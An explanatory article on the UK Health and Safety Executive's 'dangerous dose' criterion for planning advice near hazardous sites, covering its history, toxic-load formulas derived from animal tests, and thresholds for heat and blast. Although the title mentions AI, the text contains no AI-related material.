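# Dangerous dose and injury weighting: two ways to count harm around hazardous sites, and their use for AI

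## What is a dangerous dose, and why did HSE choose it over counting deaths?

Local councils in Britain decide whether to allow new homes, shops or schools near plants that could release toxic gas, burn or explode. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for safety at work, advises them. It bases its advice on the dangerous dose, an exposure to gas, heat or blast that severely distresses almost everyone, seriously injures some people and may kill the most susceptible. HSE works out how likely a person at the proposed site is to receive at least a dangerous dose, and advises against the development if that likelihood is too high for the kind of people who would use it.

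The borough council in Dartford, east of London, refused a plan for 96 dwellings because much of the land lay in the inner planning zone around a site where the drug company GlaxoSmithKline had the right to store hazardous substances. The council called the remaining risk unacceptable and the developer appealed, according to the judgment in *Unicoin (Dartford) Ltd, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State*. Such conflicts are hard to avoid in a small and crowded country. HSE's *About land use planning* describes how factories, housing, schools and shops grew up side by side, often with the factory as the main local employer, and how the remaining empty land tends to be too remote or too valuable as countryside for industry to move there. HSE can only advise the council, which weighs safety against the need for housing and jobs and makes the decision.

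### Hazard, risk and three ways to count harm

A hazard is a situation that could cause harm, however unlikely. A tank of pressurised chlorine is a hazard even if it never leaks. Risk is the likelihood of the harm. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board oversaw the inquiry into the 2005 explosions at a Hertfordshire oil depot. Its report, *Recommendations on land use planning and the control of societal risk* (2008), distinguishes hazard from risk in this way, then introduces the terms that planners need.

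Residual risk is the risk that remains after a site's operator has taken every precaution the law requires. In its current planning methodology, HSE assumes that the operator obeys the law and advises only on this residual risk.

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a person at a given place suffers a stated harm. The person is usually a typical resident or user of a building, because the future residents of a planned house are unknown. Societal risk is the yearly chance of accidents that harm at least a given number of people. A new housing estate beside a chemical works raises the societal risk, because one accident can now harm more people, but it doesn't change the individual risk at that spot, because the plant is the same. Analysts often plot societal risk as a curve showing the yearly frequency of accidents that cause at least a given number of casualties.

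Both definitions leave open what counts as harm. One option is to count only deaths. Another is to set a harm threshold, which is a level of harm or exposure, and to treat everyone who reaches it alike. The dangerous dose is a threshold of this kind. The third option is injury weighting, which counts each grade of injury as a fixed fraction of a death and adds the injuries to the deaths to give a total in fatality-equivalents.

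The choice of measure can greatly change the measured size of an accident. Suppose 200 people breathe enough gas to reach the threshold, and 4 of them die and 40 are seriously injured. Counting deaths gives 4, while counting everyone who reached the threshold gives 200. If a serious injury counts as one tenth of a death, injury weighting gives 4 + (40 × 0.1) = 8 fatality-equivalents.

### From Flixborough to the 1989 document

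The Factory Inspectorate, one of HSE's forerunners, warned as early as 1967 that large chemical plants could cause disasters. In 1972 the government asked planning authorities to consult the inspectorate before allowing a new hazardous plant or new building near an existing one. Pantony (1982), of HSE's Major Hazards Assessment Unit, described the arrangement as voluntary. Its purpose was already to stabilise or reduce the number of people at risk.

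Two years later a cloud of vapour escaped and exploded at the Flixborough chemical works in Humberside. The explosion killed 28 workers and damaged property some distance away, though no member of the public died. The newly founded Health and Safety Commission responded by setting up an expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards. The committee accepted that nobody could clear all the land around such sites. It recommended that planners try to reduce the number of people at risk and avoid any large growth in population near an existing plant. These principles still govern HSE's policy.

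Through the 1970s and early 1980s, HSE decided how near to a hazardous site was too near mostly by professional judgement, with some calculation of how far an imagined release of gas would drift (Nussey, Pantony and Smallwood, 1992, *Health and Safety Executive's Risk Assessment Tool RISKAT*). The aim was "protection", meaning a distance that gave people a high degree of safety from the smaller and likelier accidents, and some worthwhile safety from the rare large ones. This approach invites arguments about the worst accident anyone can imagine.

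Two official studies of Canvey Island, a Thames estuary community surrounded by oil and gas plants, led HSE to pay more attention to how likely accidents were. In its evidence there in 1978 and 1981, HSE gave figures for individual and societal risk, and Nussey and colleagues say these figures spared the inquiries a fruitless dispute over worst cases. After much public and parliamentary debate, people came to regard a single accident killing 500 people once in 5,000 years as just tolerable. HSE was also criticised at a public inquiry in 1981 for not quantifying risk. It then built its own computer method, RISKAT, and published the part on toxic gas in 1985.

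When HSE began calculating likelihoods, it had to choose which harm to calculate them for, and the usual choice at the time was death. Marshall (1982) defined individual risk as the probability that somebody living in a specified place receives a fatal injury, and societal risk by the number of fatalities. The Canvey figure also counted deaths. HSE moved away from this during the 1980s. Nussey and colleagues cite papers from 1985 and 1989 on toxicity criteria, which held that lethality alone was too narrow a basis for planning. HSE set out the full case in a 1989 discussion document, *Risk criteria for land-use planning in the vicinity of major industrial hazards*. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board reprinted the relevant paragraphs nearly twenty years later.

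### The definition and its two wordings

The 1989 definition has four parts. A dose of toxic gas, heat or blast pressure is dangerous if it has all of these effects on the people who receive it:

- almost everyone suffers severe distress;
- a substantial fraction need medical attention;
- some have serious injuries that take prolonged treatment;
- any highly susceptible people might die.

HSE calls the dose "dangerous" because it can kill but will not necessarily do so. The definition uses the same four effects whether the cause is gas, fire or explosion, so HSE can add up the risks from different accidents at one spot. For a gas, HSE turns the definition into a toxic load, a figure that combines concentration with exposure time. The definition includes damage to buildings only where it could hurt people, and it excludes environmental damage.

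HSE then estimates the chance that a typical user of the development will receive "a dangerous dose or worse". Because of the words "or worse", this estimate groups an exposure that most people would survive with one that would kill everybody.

The fourth part of the definition has changed. In 1989 it said that highly susceptible people "might be killed", and HSE's guidance on toxic gases, *Assessment of the Dangerous Toxic Load (DTL) for Specified Level of Toxicity*, still uses almost the same words. HSE's planning methodology now uses "some (about 1%) fatalities" instead. It also refers to severe distress to "all" rather than to almost everyone, and to hospital treatment rather than prolonged treatment, but these smaller differences don't matter for the argument.

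Under the older wording, a dangerous dose need not kill anyone. If a thousand fit adults received one and none was highly susceptible, all of them could survive. Under the newer wording, the same dose should kill about ten in a thousand members of the general public. That figure probably comes from toxicology. HSE's toxicologists read the four effects as describing an exposure on the verge of causing a low percentage of deaths, so they used the conditions that kill around 1% of laboratory animals as the nearest measurable equivalent. But including the figure in the planning methodology makes the dangerous dose partly a statement about the risk of death, and HSE originally adopted the dangerous dose because such statements are unreliable.

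### The 1989 argument, step by step

Before raising its objections, HSE acknowledged that a criterion based on death looks attractive because it is simple and lets people compare the danger from a chemical plant with other dangers in life.

HSE argued that people care about serious injury as well as death, so a count of deaths leaves out part of what they want protection from. This is hard to dispute, since an accident that put three hundred people in hospital and killed nobody would add nothing to the count. But the point does not favour a threshold over injury weighting, which also covers injuries and has the advantage of counting them. The definition of a dangerous dose includes injury, but HSE's calculation does not measure how badly hurt people are once they have passed the threshold. Nussey and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared fire with gas. A burn may leave a permanent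 scar, while the damage from a non-lethal dose of gas may be temporary, so even calling two doses "equally dangerous" takes some judgement.

HSE's next objection was that it is impossible to calculate a particular person's risk of dying from a given exposure. In its example, a cloud of chlorine drifts over a cross-section of the population. Some people will suffer much more than others, and a proportion may die, some because a weakness made them vulnerable and others because they stood where the gas was thicker. No one can identify these people beforehand. HSE conceded that a probit, a formula that turns a dose into the share of a population expected to suffer a stated harm, can estimate what proportion would die, though with uncertainties of its own.

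That concession is a large one for a planning decision. The council has to judge a block of flats whose future residents are unknown, rather than choose for a particular person, so a proportion is about the most anyone could ask for.

The objection also applies to the dangerous dose itself. Nussey and colleagues wrote that a dose that would distress a fit young man would probably kill an old person or somebody with lung disease, so whether a dose is dangerous depends on who receives it, just as whether it is fatal does. The four-part definition avoids this by describing a population, in which nearly all are distressed, some are badly hurt and a few may die. But these are proportions, and HSE had just rejected proportions as an answer to the problem of individual risk. If HSE can say that a dose will seriously injure "some" of those who receive it, it is hard to see why it could not also say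 that the dose will kill about one in a hundred, as it now does in its planning methodology.

The objection is still partly right. With a dangerous dose, toxicologists judge human susceptibility once, when they set the dose for a substance. After that, the calculation covers where the gas goes and how concentrated it is when it gets there. A calculation of deaths has to include an assumption about the human body throughout, and that assumption can change the result enormously. Nussey and colleagues calculated the risk, for a chlorine plant, of receiving a dose that gives at least a 50% chance of death, and varied how heavily people were assumed to breathe. At 750 metres, the results differed by a factor of about 30. The range is plausible, since a vigorously active person may take in twelve or more times as much air as a person at rest.

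A person who runs will also reach a dangerous dose sooner than one who sits still. HSE leaves this out of the calculation by fixing one dose for each gas, and Nussey and colleagues thought that dose made some allowance for exertion. The uneven cloud is harder to deal with, because pockets of thick gas determine who receives a dangerous dose just as they determine who dies. This part of the chlorine example therefore counts equally against both measures.

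HSE then considered using a person of average susceptibility, but rejected this because an average may hide a very wide spread. In an invented example where nine residents in ten have a 1% chance of dying from a given exposure and the tenth has a 50% chance, the average is 5.9%. That figure is nearly useless for judging any one resident's danger, but it gives the correct expected number of deaths, which is 59 among a thousand such people. So averages mislead if the council wants to be sure that no individual bears an unfair share of the risk, but it needs the average to know how much harm the development would add.

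HSE still relied on averages. Its formula refers to a "typical user" of the development, and Nussey and colleagues say that most assessments assume a person who is average in the factors that determine the dose, such as how quickly they can get indoors. An infirm person who cannot get indoors quickly will receive more gas than the calculation allows for.

The last alternative was to protect the person most at risk. HSE replied that susceptibility has no obvious limit. People with severe breathing problems may be extremely sensitive, and there could always be a case worse than the assumed "worst case". That seems right about the literal worst case, but HSE could still choose a cut-off, such as the most sensitive 1% or 5% of the public. The fourth part of the dangerous dose does roughly this, because it is set at the point where the most susceptible people begin to die.

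For buildings meant for vulnerable people, HSE lowers the permitted likelihood of a dangerous dose but keeps the dose the same. In 1989 it suggested that a one-in-a-million yearly chance of receiving a dangerous dose would not be significant for ordinary housing. For housing for the elderly it proposed about three in ten million, because the same dose would be more likely to kill them. This adjustment is sensible, but the factor of three is a judgement. If a dangerous dose killed 1% of the general public and 10% of care home residents (the second figure is only an illustration), a limit three times stricter would still leave the residents with about three times the risk of death.

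HSE's own conclusion in 1989 was modest: a criterion other than death would avoid "some of these problems".

### Broad criteria and spurious accuracy

HSE's specialists answered doubts about so loose a definition by defending the looseness as honest. Nussey and colleagues argued that broad criteria avoid "a spurious impression of accuracy", which they thought probits often create. HSE's toxicology guidance gives the reasons: people differ widely in their response, the cloud will contain patches of high and low concentration, and the toxicity data are seldom good enough to predict precise effects. It adds that people without scientific training find the four effects fairly easy to understand, which is useful for planning committees.

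This is a fair defence of the wording, but a less convincing one of how HSE uses it. The calculation needs one exact dose for each substance, and a line on a map then separates land where HSE objects to new houses from land where it does not. The choice of dose is still uncertain, but a councillor is unlikely to notice that. Estimating deaths as a range, such as "between 2 and 60", would also avoid false precision, though it would be much harder to turn into a yes or a no.

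Consistency is a better argument, though Nussey and colleagues mention it only briefly. HSE applied the same dose in every assessment of a given gas, so two developers with similar sites got similar advice, and local planning authorities found the method acceptable. That matters a lot for an office that was then handling several thousand cases a year, several hundred of them in detail. But the same argument would support a fixed rule that counts deaths. The Buncefield Board, which wanted planners to use the risk of fatality instead, said in 2008 that many of the considerations behind the 1989 choice "have been overcome".

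HSE never stopped counting deaths for purposes other than planning advice. Operators of the most hazardous sites must estimate in their safety reports how many people a major accident would kill. For offshore oil and gas installations, HSE's guidance gives the highest importance to a consistent set of criteria for assessing fatalities. *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE's 2001 general policy on risk, classes an accident that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if it is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. The technical difficulties that HSE described in 1989 apply to all of these estimates. HSE evidently accepted those difficulties when considering how large a disaster might be, but preferred to avoid them when advising on whether another house should be built near a hazardous site.

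## How is the dangerous dose worked out for a toxic gas?

HSE cannot put a phrase like "severe distress to almost everyone" into a computer model of a drifting gas cloud, so it gives each gas a number called the SLOT DTL. SLOT, or Specified Level of Toxicity, is HSE's name for the four effects when a gas causes them. DTL, or Dangerous Toxic Load, is the amount of exposure that should produce them. For most gases, this number comes from experiments in which rats or mice breathed the gas and some of them died.

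### Concentration and time

The harm a gas does depends on how concentrated it is and how long a person breathes it. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

toxic load = c × t

Here c is the concentration in parts per million (ppm) and t is the time in minutes. Toxicologists call this Haber's law. HSE's example is methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal in 1984. Animal data suggest that 150 ppm for 5 minutes is a dangerous dose, and so is 25 ppm for 30 minutes. In both cases, the concentration multiplied by the time is 750, so the SLOT DTL for methyl isocyanate is 750 ppm·min.

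Under Haber's law, halving the concentration always doubles the time it takes to reach the same harm. Many gases do not behave like this, because a short exposure to thick gas does more damage than a long exposure to thin gas. HSE allows for this by raising the concentration to a power, n:

toxic load = cⁿ × t

For sulphur dioxide, the exponent n is 2. A dangerous dose is 965 ppm for 5 minutes or 394 ppm for 30 minutes. In both cases, squaring the concentration and multiplying by the minutes gives about 4.66 million.

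The exponent n sets how much concentration matters relative to time. If the concentration doubles, a person reaches the same load in half the time when n is 1, and in a quarter of the time when n is 2. For hydrogen sulphide, HSE uses an n of 4, so the time falls to a sixteenth. The table shows the concentration that gives a dangerous dose for three gases. The chlorine figures are calculated from its SLOT DTL of 108,000 ppm²·min.

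| Minutes | Methyl isocyanate (n = 1) | Sulphur dioxide (n = 2) | Chlorine (n = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 ppm | 965 ppm | 147 ppm |
| 10 | 78 ppm | 682 ppm | 104 ppm |
| 30 | 25 ppm | 394 ppm | 60 ppm |
| 60 | 12 ppm | 279 ppm | 42 ppm |
| 120 | 6 ppm | 197 ppm | 30 ppm |

Haber's law came out of early German research on war gases, particularly phosgene. Withers and Lees write in *The Assessment of Major Hazards* that Flury, who had described the phosgene work, was among those who later warned against applying the law indiscriminately. Later experiments gave a value of about 2 for the exponent n for many irritant gases, which attack the airways and lungs. Withers and Lees accepted the formula with n as the best method available at the time, but they called it "rather mechanistic" and did not think it satisfactory.

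### From animal tests to a load

HSE's procedure follows a 1993 paper by the toxicologists Fairhurst and Turner, who also argued there for keeping the four effects broad. Good toxicity data are scarce, so the method uses the kind that toxicologists are most likely to have.

Accident reports rarely record how much gas the victims breathed or for how long, so HSE starts with tests in which animals breathe the gas once, for up to four hours. Most of these tests measure the LC50, the concentration that kills half the animals in a given time. In a real accident, the wind may carry the gas away within minutes, but in some weather people near the site could breathe it for hours.

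Turner and Fairhurst, in *Toxicology of Substances in Relation to Major Hazards*, worked through the procedure for hydrogen fluoride in 1990. They first looked for human data and found an experiment in which two volunteers breathed the gas for up to three minutes. At 32 ppm the volunteers noticed a sour taste and mild irritation, and at 122 ppm the irritation was marked and their skin smarted. The experiment did not help them find a dose that would seriously injure people.

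The next step is to choose a species, and HSE uses the most sensitive one tested unless there is a good reason not to. Turner and Fairhurst acknowledged that monkeys might be expected to respond more like people, but there was very little monkey data. For a 60-minute exposure, the LC50 was 1,774 ppm in monkeys, 966 to 1,395 ppm in rats and 342 to 501 ppm in mice. They used the lowest mouse result, which is about a fifth of the monkey figure.

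HSE then estimates the concentration that would kill about 1% of the animals. Observing this directly would require at least 100 animals in a group, but routine tests use 5 or 10. If there are enough results at different concentrations, a toxicologist can fit a probit curve or estimate the 1% point by judgement. For hydrogen fluoride, the curve gave about 205 ppm, although in groups of ten mice the first death occurred at 278 ppm. Turner and Fairhurst chose 200 ppm for 60 minutes. If there are too few results, HSE divides the LC50 by 4, which would have given about 86 ppm for hydrogen fluoride.

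That gives one concentration for one exposure time. To extend the result to other times, HSE needs n. If experimenters have measured the LC50 for several exposure times, preferably in one study, a toxicologist can find n by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the concentrations and times (linear regression). For hydrogen fluoride, only one study was suitable. It exposed rats for 5 to 60 minutes and gave an n of about 2, so the hydrogen fluoride load combined a concentration from mice with an exponent from rats. When there are no data for n, HSE usually sets it to 1.

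The last step is to calculate the toxic load. With n at 2, exposure to 200 ppm for 60 minutes gives a load of 200² × 60 = 2,400,000 ppm²·min. Exposure to 693 ppm for 5 minutes or 141 ppm for two hours gives the same load.

When a chemical has no inhalation data, HSE may use the known toxicity of a chemical with a similar structure, or the load for one of the most poisonous substances it has already assessed, provided the physical properties match. *Assessment of Toxic Risks from Warehouse Fires* (Atkinson and Briggs, 2019), by two HSE specialists, uses a conversion from Fairhurst and Turner for products that lack an LC50. It multiplies the LD50, the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight that kills half the animals, by 0.014 to estimate the four-hour LC50 in milligrams per litre of air.

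### Why deaths stand in for injuries

The procedure counts dead animals, although three of the four effects in the definition describe distress or injury. An exposure at which the most susceptible people might die must be near the bottom of the lethal range, and HSE takes 1% mortality as a marker for that. Counting deaths is also practical, because acute inhalation tests nearly always report them, while hardly any report the exposure at which a substantial fraction of the animals would need treatment.

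A dose that kills 1% of those exposed is a fair guide to where serious injury starts only if such injury begins at about the same exposure as death. Hydrogen fluoride seems to meet that condition. Turner and Fairhurst found reports of severe toxicity and organ damage only at exposures near or within the lethal range. In one study, rats that breathed half the LC50 had irritated eyes and noses but little or no tissue damage, and none died.

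But a gas that scars the lungs at a tenth of its lethal concentration would pass the same test, and HSE would set its threshold far too high. Ordinary lethality studies might not reveal the problem, because experimenters usually watch the animals for only a week or two. Turner and Fairhurst thought hydrogen fluoride might cause disfiguring skin burns and permanent eye damage, and had no information about other long-term effects. The substitution may well be sound for most irritant gases, but it is still an assumption about each gas that counting deaths cannot confirm.

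### Chlorine worked through

HSE gives chlorine an n of 2 and a SLOT DTL of 108,000 ppm²·min. The concentration that amounts to a dangerous dose over 10 minutes is the square root of 108,000/10, or about 104 ppm. For 30 minutes it is 60 ppm, and for an hour it is about 42 ppm.

When the concentration changes during an exposure, the loads for each period are added together. Suppose a woman stands in her garden for 5 minutes in 80 ppm of chlorine, then goes indoors and breathes 20 ppm for another 25 minutes. Her load is (80² × 5) + (20² × 25) = 42,000, well short of a dangerous dose. If she had stayed in the garden for the full half hour, her load would have been 192,000. This is why HSE's models give so much weight to whether people can get indoors.

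The chlorine threshold has hardly changed in forty years. In 1985, Pape and Nussey's *A Basic Approach for the Analysis of Risks from Major Toxic Hazards* described the first version of HSE's risk program. The paper used a chlorine limit from a 1974 conference paper by Dicken, which was 100 ppm for a 10-minute exposure. Dicken had labelled the limit "fatal". Pape and Nussey did not know how many people it would kill, but expected every survivor to need hospital treatment. HSE's present description is less severe, with a "substantial fraction" needing medical attention, although the concentration is nearly the same.

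### How far out could the number be?

The dose HSE has chosen is hard to estimate. Withers and Lees explained that toxicity estimates are less accurate at the extremes of mortality than in the middle, so it is harder to find the distance at which 1% to 10% of people would die than to estimate the total number of deaths. In one study of dogs breathing chlorine, the confidence interval was narrowest at 50% mortality and very wide at 1%. This is partly because tests use small groups of animals. If a concentration kills 1% of animals on average, about 90% of groups of ten will have no deaths. Even if it kills 20%, about 11% of groups will have none.

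The LC50 is more certain, though laboratories still get different values for it. For mice breathing chlorine for 30 minutes, Withers and Lees found about a twofold difference between studies, even though each study reported fairly narrow confidence limits. The gap was wider for hydrogen fluoride. One laboratory measured a five-minute LC50 of 4,970 ppm in rats, and another measured 18,200 ppm.

Dividing the LC50 by 4 may be about right or far too cautious, depending on how steeply deaths rise with concentration. Withers and Lees estimated that the chlorine concentration that kills 90% of animals is about four times the one that kills 10%. If mortality follows the usual lognormal curve, the 1% point is the LC50 divided by about 3.5, so 4 is a good approximation. But HSE also publishes the load that would kill half the people who receive it (the SLOD DTL), and its two chlorine loads imply a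 divisor of only 2.1. For a gas with a curve that steep, a quarter of the LC50 would kill roughly one person in 100,000 instead of one in 100. The curve is not very reliable that far into its tail, but the difference is large enough to make "about 1%" doubtful for any gas whose load came from the default.

The default value of n can err in the opposite direction. Atkinson and Briggs convert a four-hour LC50 into a 30-minute one by multiplying by 8, because 30 minutes is an eighth of four hours and they take n as 1. If the true n were 2, the right multiplier would be 2.8, and their 30-minute threshold would be nearly three times too high. For a five-minute cloud, a threshold derived from the same test would be almost seven times too high. Setting n to 1 is cautious only when applying a short test to a longer exposure, and many accidental clouds are shorter than the tests.

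Nussey and colleagues described HSE's general policy on risk estimates as a "cautious best estimate", which means realistic assumptions where HSE can justify them and some overestimate of the risk where it cannot. Using the most sensitive species fits this policy, and dividing by 4 usually does too, but setting n to 1 may not. Withers and Lees preferred to make the toxicity estimate as realistic as possible and leave each user to add caution afterwards. That order seems better, because a council could then see how much of its safety margin came from evidence and how much from policy.

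Differences in breathing introduce another error. To apply an animal result to people, Withers and Lees wanted one allowance for how an animal's breathing during the test differs from its breathing at rest, and another for how a person's breathing in an accident differs from breathing at rest. Even with good measurements, a toxicologist would need a model of how the gas acts in the body to use them. The standard models describe drugs that build up in the blood until the body eliminates them, and they don't fit irritant gases, which attack the lungs directly. Pape and Nussey left escape on foot out of their calculation partly because running would make people inhale more gas.

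When n is greater than 1, a fluctuating concentration gives a higher toxic load than a steady one with the same average. Thirty minutes in a steady 60 ppm of chlorine gives a load of 108,000, exactly a dangerous dose. Fifteen minutes at 120 ppm and fifteen in clean air have the same average concentration but give 216,000. Pape and Nussey assumed that the concentration at each spot stayed constant while the cloud passed, so their method would understate the load from a gusty cloud. However, the effects of peaks may not add up in this way, since the body may recover a little between them.

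Planners need to know how far these errors move the boundary. Pape and Nussey tested this for an imaginary chlorine plant. Changing the balance between concentration and time made little difference. They then replaced a limit of about 67 ppm for 30 minutes with one of 400 ppm, which may be the LC50 for healthy people, and the distance at which the risk fell to the same low level shrank from 750 to 300 metres. A sixfold change in concentration therefore changed the distance by a factor of 2.5. By rough scaling, a twofold error in the LC50 would change it by about 30%. An error of that size is tolerable for a national policy, but not for someone who owns land between the two possible boundaries.

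### HSE's defence and the values since

HSE admits most of these weaknesses. Its list includes the difficulty of extrapolating from animals, test data of poor or unknown quality, the frequent use of n = 1 as a default, and doubt about whether the load formula applies to every substance. It answers that the method is "probably the best that can be achieved" with current data and knowledge, and that a regulator should be consistent and transparent.

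The published loads make HSE's arithmetic easy to check, but HSE's table does not mark which values are defaults. A reader can sometimes detect them by dividing the load that kills half by the SLOT DTL. When n is 1 and HSE has divided the LC50 by 4, this ratio should be exactly 4, as it is for dozens of substances in the table. For sulphur dioxide, where n is 2, the ratio is exactly 16, or 4², so its threshold very probably came from the default as well. For methyl isocyanate the ratio is only 2.2, which suggests that its threshold did not.

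This limits how consistent HSE can claim to be. It treats all chlorine plants alike, but a dangerous dose of sulphur dioxide may not carry the same chance of death as a dangerous dose of methyl isocyanate. HSE still describes both in the same words and adds their likelihoods together.

HSE does revise its values. The current table gives hydrogen fluoride an n of 1, instead of the 2 used in 1990, and a SLOT DTL of 12,000 ppm·min. The 60-minute threshold is still 200 ppm, but the 5-minute threshold has risen by a factor of about 3.5, from 693 to 2,400 ppm. The table gives no reason for the change. A possible reason is that the five-minute LC50 of 6,247 ppm and the 60-minute values in the 1990 mouse data fit an n of about 1. However, those figures came from different laboratories, and the rat study that covered several exposure times pointed to an n of 2.

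The Dutch, Norwegians and Belgians also use HSE's values for carbon dioxide, which matter more now that companies plan to capture the gas and pipe it to underground stores. HSE sets n at 8, so exposure time has little effect on the dangerous concentration, which is about 7.9% carbon dioxide in the air for ten minutes or 6.3% for an hour. HSE held a meeting about these values in September 2025. In *CCSA Heath and Safety Working Group Meeting*, a presentation to the carbon capture industry, HSE policy adviser Jeffrey (2025) called the supporting data "complicated" and said that animals respond to carbon dioxide very differently from humans. Jeffrey added that separate formulas for high and low concentrations might be better, but there are not enough data to develop them.

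## How is the same level of harm set for heat and blast?

HSE adds together the risks from gas, fire and explosion at a given place, so it needs a dose of heat and a strength of blast that harm people about as much as a dangerous dose of chlorine. The heat threshold is 1,000 thermal dose units (tdu), and analysts usually quote an overpressure of 140 millibars (mbar) for blast. A threshold is easier to set for heat, because a burn depends mainly on how much heat reaches the skin, while the harm from a blast depends mostly on the building a person is in.

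### From heat flux to thermal dose

Engineers measure the heat reaching a surface as a flux, in kilowatts per square metre (kW/m²). Strong summer sunshine delivers about 1 kW/m². The thermal dose combines flux with time, much as a toxic load combines concentration with time:

thermal dose = q^(4/3) × t

Here q is the flux and t is the exposure in seconds. If the flux doubles, the dose builds up about 2.5 times as fast, so a person receives the same dose in about 40% of the time.

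In *Illustrative model of a risk based land use planning system*, Crossthwaite (2008) modelled fires at a fuel depot for the Buncefield Board, using doses of 1,000 and 1,800 tdu. He adjusted the model until its distances to 1,000 tdu were close to HSE's. A dose of 1,800 tdu kills about half of the people exposed, and analysts commonly quote 500 tdu for vulnerable people. The table shows the steady flux that gives each dose.

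| Exposure | 500 tdu | 1,000 tdu | 1,800 tdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 19 kW/m² | 32 kW/m² | 49 kW/m² |
| 30 seconds | 8 kW/m² | 14 kW/m² | 22 kW/m² |
| 60 seconds | 5 kW/m² | 8 kW/m² | 13 kW/m² |

The separate figure for vulnerable people differs from the method for gas, where HSE keeps the dose the same and lowers the permitted likelihood. Crossthwaite explains that HSE generally judged sites with flammable materials by how far a given level of harm would reach, without calculating how likely it was. HSE therefore has to allow for frailty in the dose, because this method has no likelihood to lower.

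### Why the flux is raised to 4/3

A person who receives 1,000 tdu in ten seconds absorbs about 320 kilojoules per square metre of exposed skin. A person who receives the same dose over a minute absorbs nearly 500. Slow heating does less damage per unit of energy because the heat has time to spread into deeper tissue, which keeps the skin cooler.

According to HSE's *Fire Effects*, injury begins when the skin reaches 44°C and continues while it stays above that temperature. HSE states that the rate of injury triples with each further degree and is about 100 times higher at 50°C than at 44°C. These figures don't quite agree, because tripling over six degrees would make the rate 729 times higher, while a hundredfold rise means the rate slightly more than doubles per degree. With either figure, a few degrees greatly increase the rate of injury, which is why the heat flux matters more than the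 exposure time.

The exponent on the flux would be 1 if only the total heat mattered, and about 2 if only the skin's peak temperature mattered, because the surface temperature of a thick solid under steady heating rises in proportion to the flux times the square root of the time. Burns depend on both the temperature and how long it lasts, and the exponent of 4/3 lies between these two values. It is a fit to burn data, so there is no reason to expect it to work at every flux.

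The formula fails badly at low heat intensities. By the formula, someone in strong sunshine would receive a dangerous dose in under 17 minutes. HSE's guidance for oil and gas installations, *Indicative human vulnerability to the hazardous agents present offshore*, lists 1.6 kW/m² for ten minutes as an exposure that a worker without heavy clothing can survive and still escape. That comes to about 1,120 tdu, more than the dangerous dose used in planning. The error matters little for a fireball, which is intense and brief, but it could matter for someone far from a fire that burns for an hour.

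### The burn evidence

The offshore guidance gives three exposures at which deaths begin, and three that kill about half of the people exposed. Converted into thermal doses, they are:

| Flux | Deaths begin | Dose | About half die | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 kW/m² | 32 seconds | 930 tdu | 1 minute | 1,740 tdu |
| 6 kW/m² | 90 seconds | 980 tdu | 3 minutes | 1,960 tdu |
| 4 kW/m² | 160 seconds | 1,020 tdu | 5 minutes | 1,900 tdu |

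The doses in each column are close together even though the flux varies by a factor of three, so HSE's figures are consistent with the 4/3 rule in this range. HSE may have used the rule to produce some of those figures, which would weaken this support. A report for HSE (2004) put the dose that kills half the people exposed at 2,000 tdu and recommended that figure for the whole offshore industry. The report avoided probits, partly because the curve linking thermal dose to harm is uncertain, and concentrated on the levels of harm at which 1–5%, 50% and 100% of people die.

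HSE describes the lowest of these levels as 1–5% killed, half in hospital and the rest in severe distress. This is very close to the definition of a dangerous dose and supports 1,000 tdu as the threshold, but it leaves a fivefold range in the share killed. The same guidance gives 6 kW/m² for 90 seconds both as the point where deaths begin and as the most a worker can receive with a negligible chance of death. Those descriptions are hard to reconcile if the exposure kills even one worker in a hundred. If the figures describe offshore workers, who are adults of working age, 1,000 tdu would presumably kill a larger share of the general public.

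The distance to a given dose also depends on whether people run away. In Crossthwaite's model, a person runs 75 metres away from the fire at 2.5 metres per second, which takes 30 seconds. Someone who stood still for 30 seconds in 14 kW/m² would receive about 1,000 tdu. For a burning pool 100 metres across, the flux falls to 14 kW/m² at 110 metres from the centre, but a person who runs can start 85 metres from the centre and receive no more than 1,000 tdu.

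Being indoors protects people differently from fire than from gas. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority noted in its *Cover Note Amendments to Guidance on TLUP* (March 2026), which proposed new planning guidance, that people indoors are generally safe from a fireball because it is so short, unless the heat is strong enough to set the house alight quickly. A pool of burning fuel lasts longer. Crossthwaite assumed that people outdoors could probably get away from such a fire, but that one in ten people indoors would die where the heat was 14 to 25 kW/m², and nine in ten where it was above 25.

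### Blast and the strength of the building

Overpressure is the rise above normal air pressure as a blast wave passes. An overpressure of 140 mbar is about a seventh of atmospheric pressure. On one side of a door with an area of two square metres, it exerts a force equal to the weight of nearly three tonnes.

The human body withstands blast pressure better than a house does. HSE's offshore guidance lists 210 mbar as a pressure that people outdoors can survive and still be able to escape. Deaths begin at 250 to 350 mbar, and about half of those exposed die at 500 mbar. The blast may also kill people by throwing them against something. These deaths begin at an impact speed of 6.4 metres per second, and about half of people die at 16.5. A pressure of 140 mbar counts as a dangerous dose because many ordinary buildings can collapse, or lose walls and windows, at about that pressure or less. By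 these figures, it would not be a dangerous dose in an open field.

Some of the evidence on buildings comes from the Second World War, when investigators graded the damage to bombed houses. Crossthwaite used these grades, along with a computer program for assessing buildings, to estimate overpressures from the damage around the Buncefield depot. He then assumed a chance of death for people inside each of five types of building. The table gives the lowest and highest of these five chances at each overpressure.

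| Peak overpressure | Safest building type | Most dangerous building type |
|---|---|---|
| 30–70 mbar | 0.004% | 1.2% |
| 70–100 mbar | 0.005% | 3.3% |
| 100–140 mbar | 0.005% | 7% |
| 140–150 mbar | 0.9% | 16% |
| 150–350 mbar | 0.9% | 35% |
| Above 350 mbar | 24% | 65% |

At 140 to 150 mbar, the chance of death differs by a factor of about 18 between building types. If a dangerous dose is meant to kill about 1% of the people exposed, 140 mbar is right for the safest type. People in the most vulnerable type reach that risk somewhere between 30 and 70 mbar. These figures are assumptions in a consultant's model, and the steps between bands are crude, but no likely correction would make a single overpressure equally dangerous in all five building types.

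HSE could set a different threshold for each type of construction, but this would be awkward for planning advice. A council often has to decide whether to allow housing before anyone has settled how to build it, and owners can later add extensions and large windows. A single figure avoids these problems but is wrong for most buildings, and the resulting error in distance can be large. For a flammable cloud of 100,000 cubic metres, Crossthwaite's more severe estimate puts 160 mbar at 220 metres from the centre and 80 mbar at 366 metres, so halving the threshold would extend the affected distance by two thirds.

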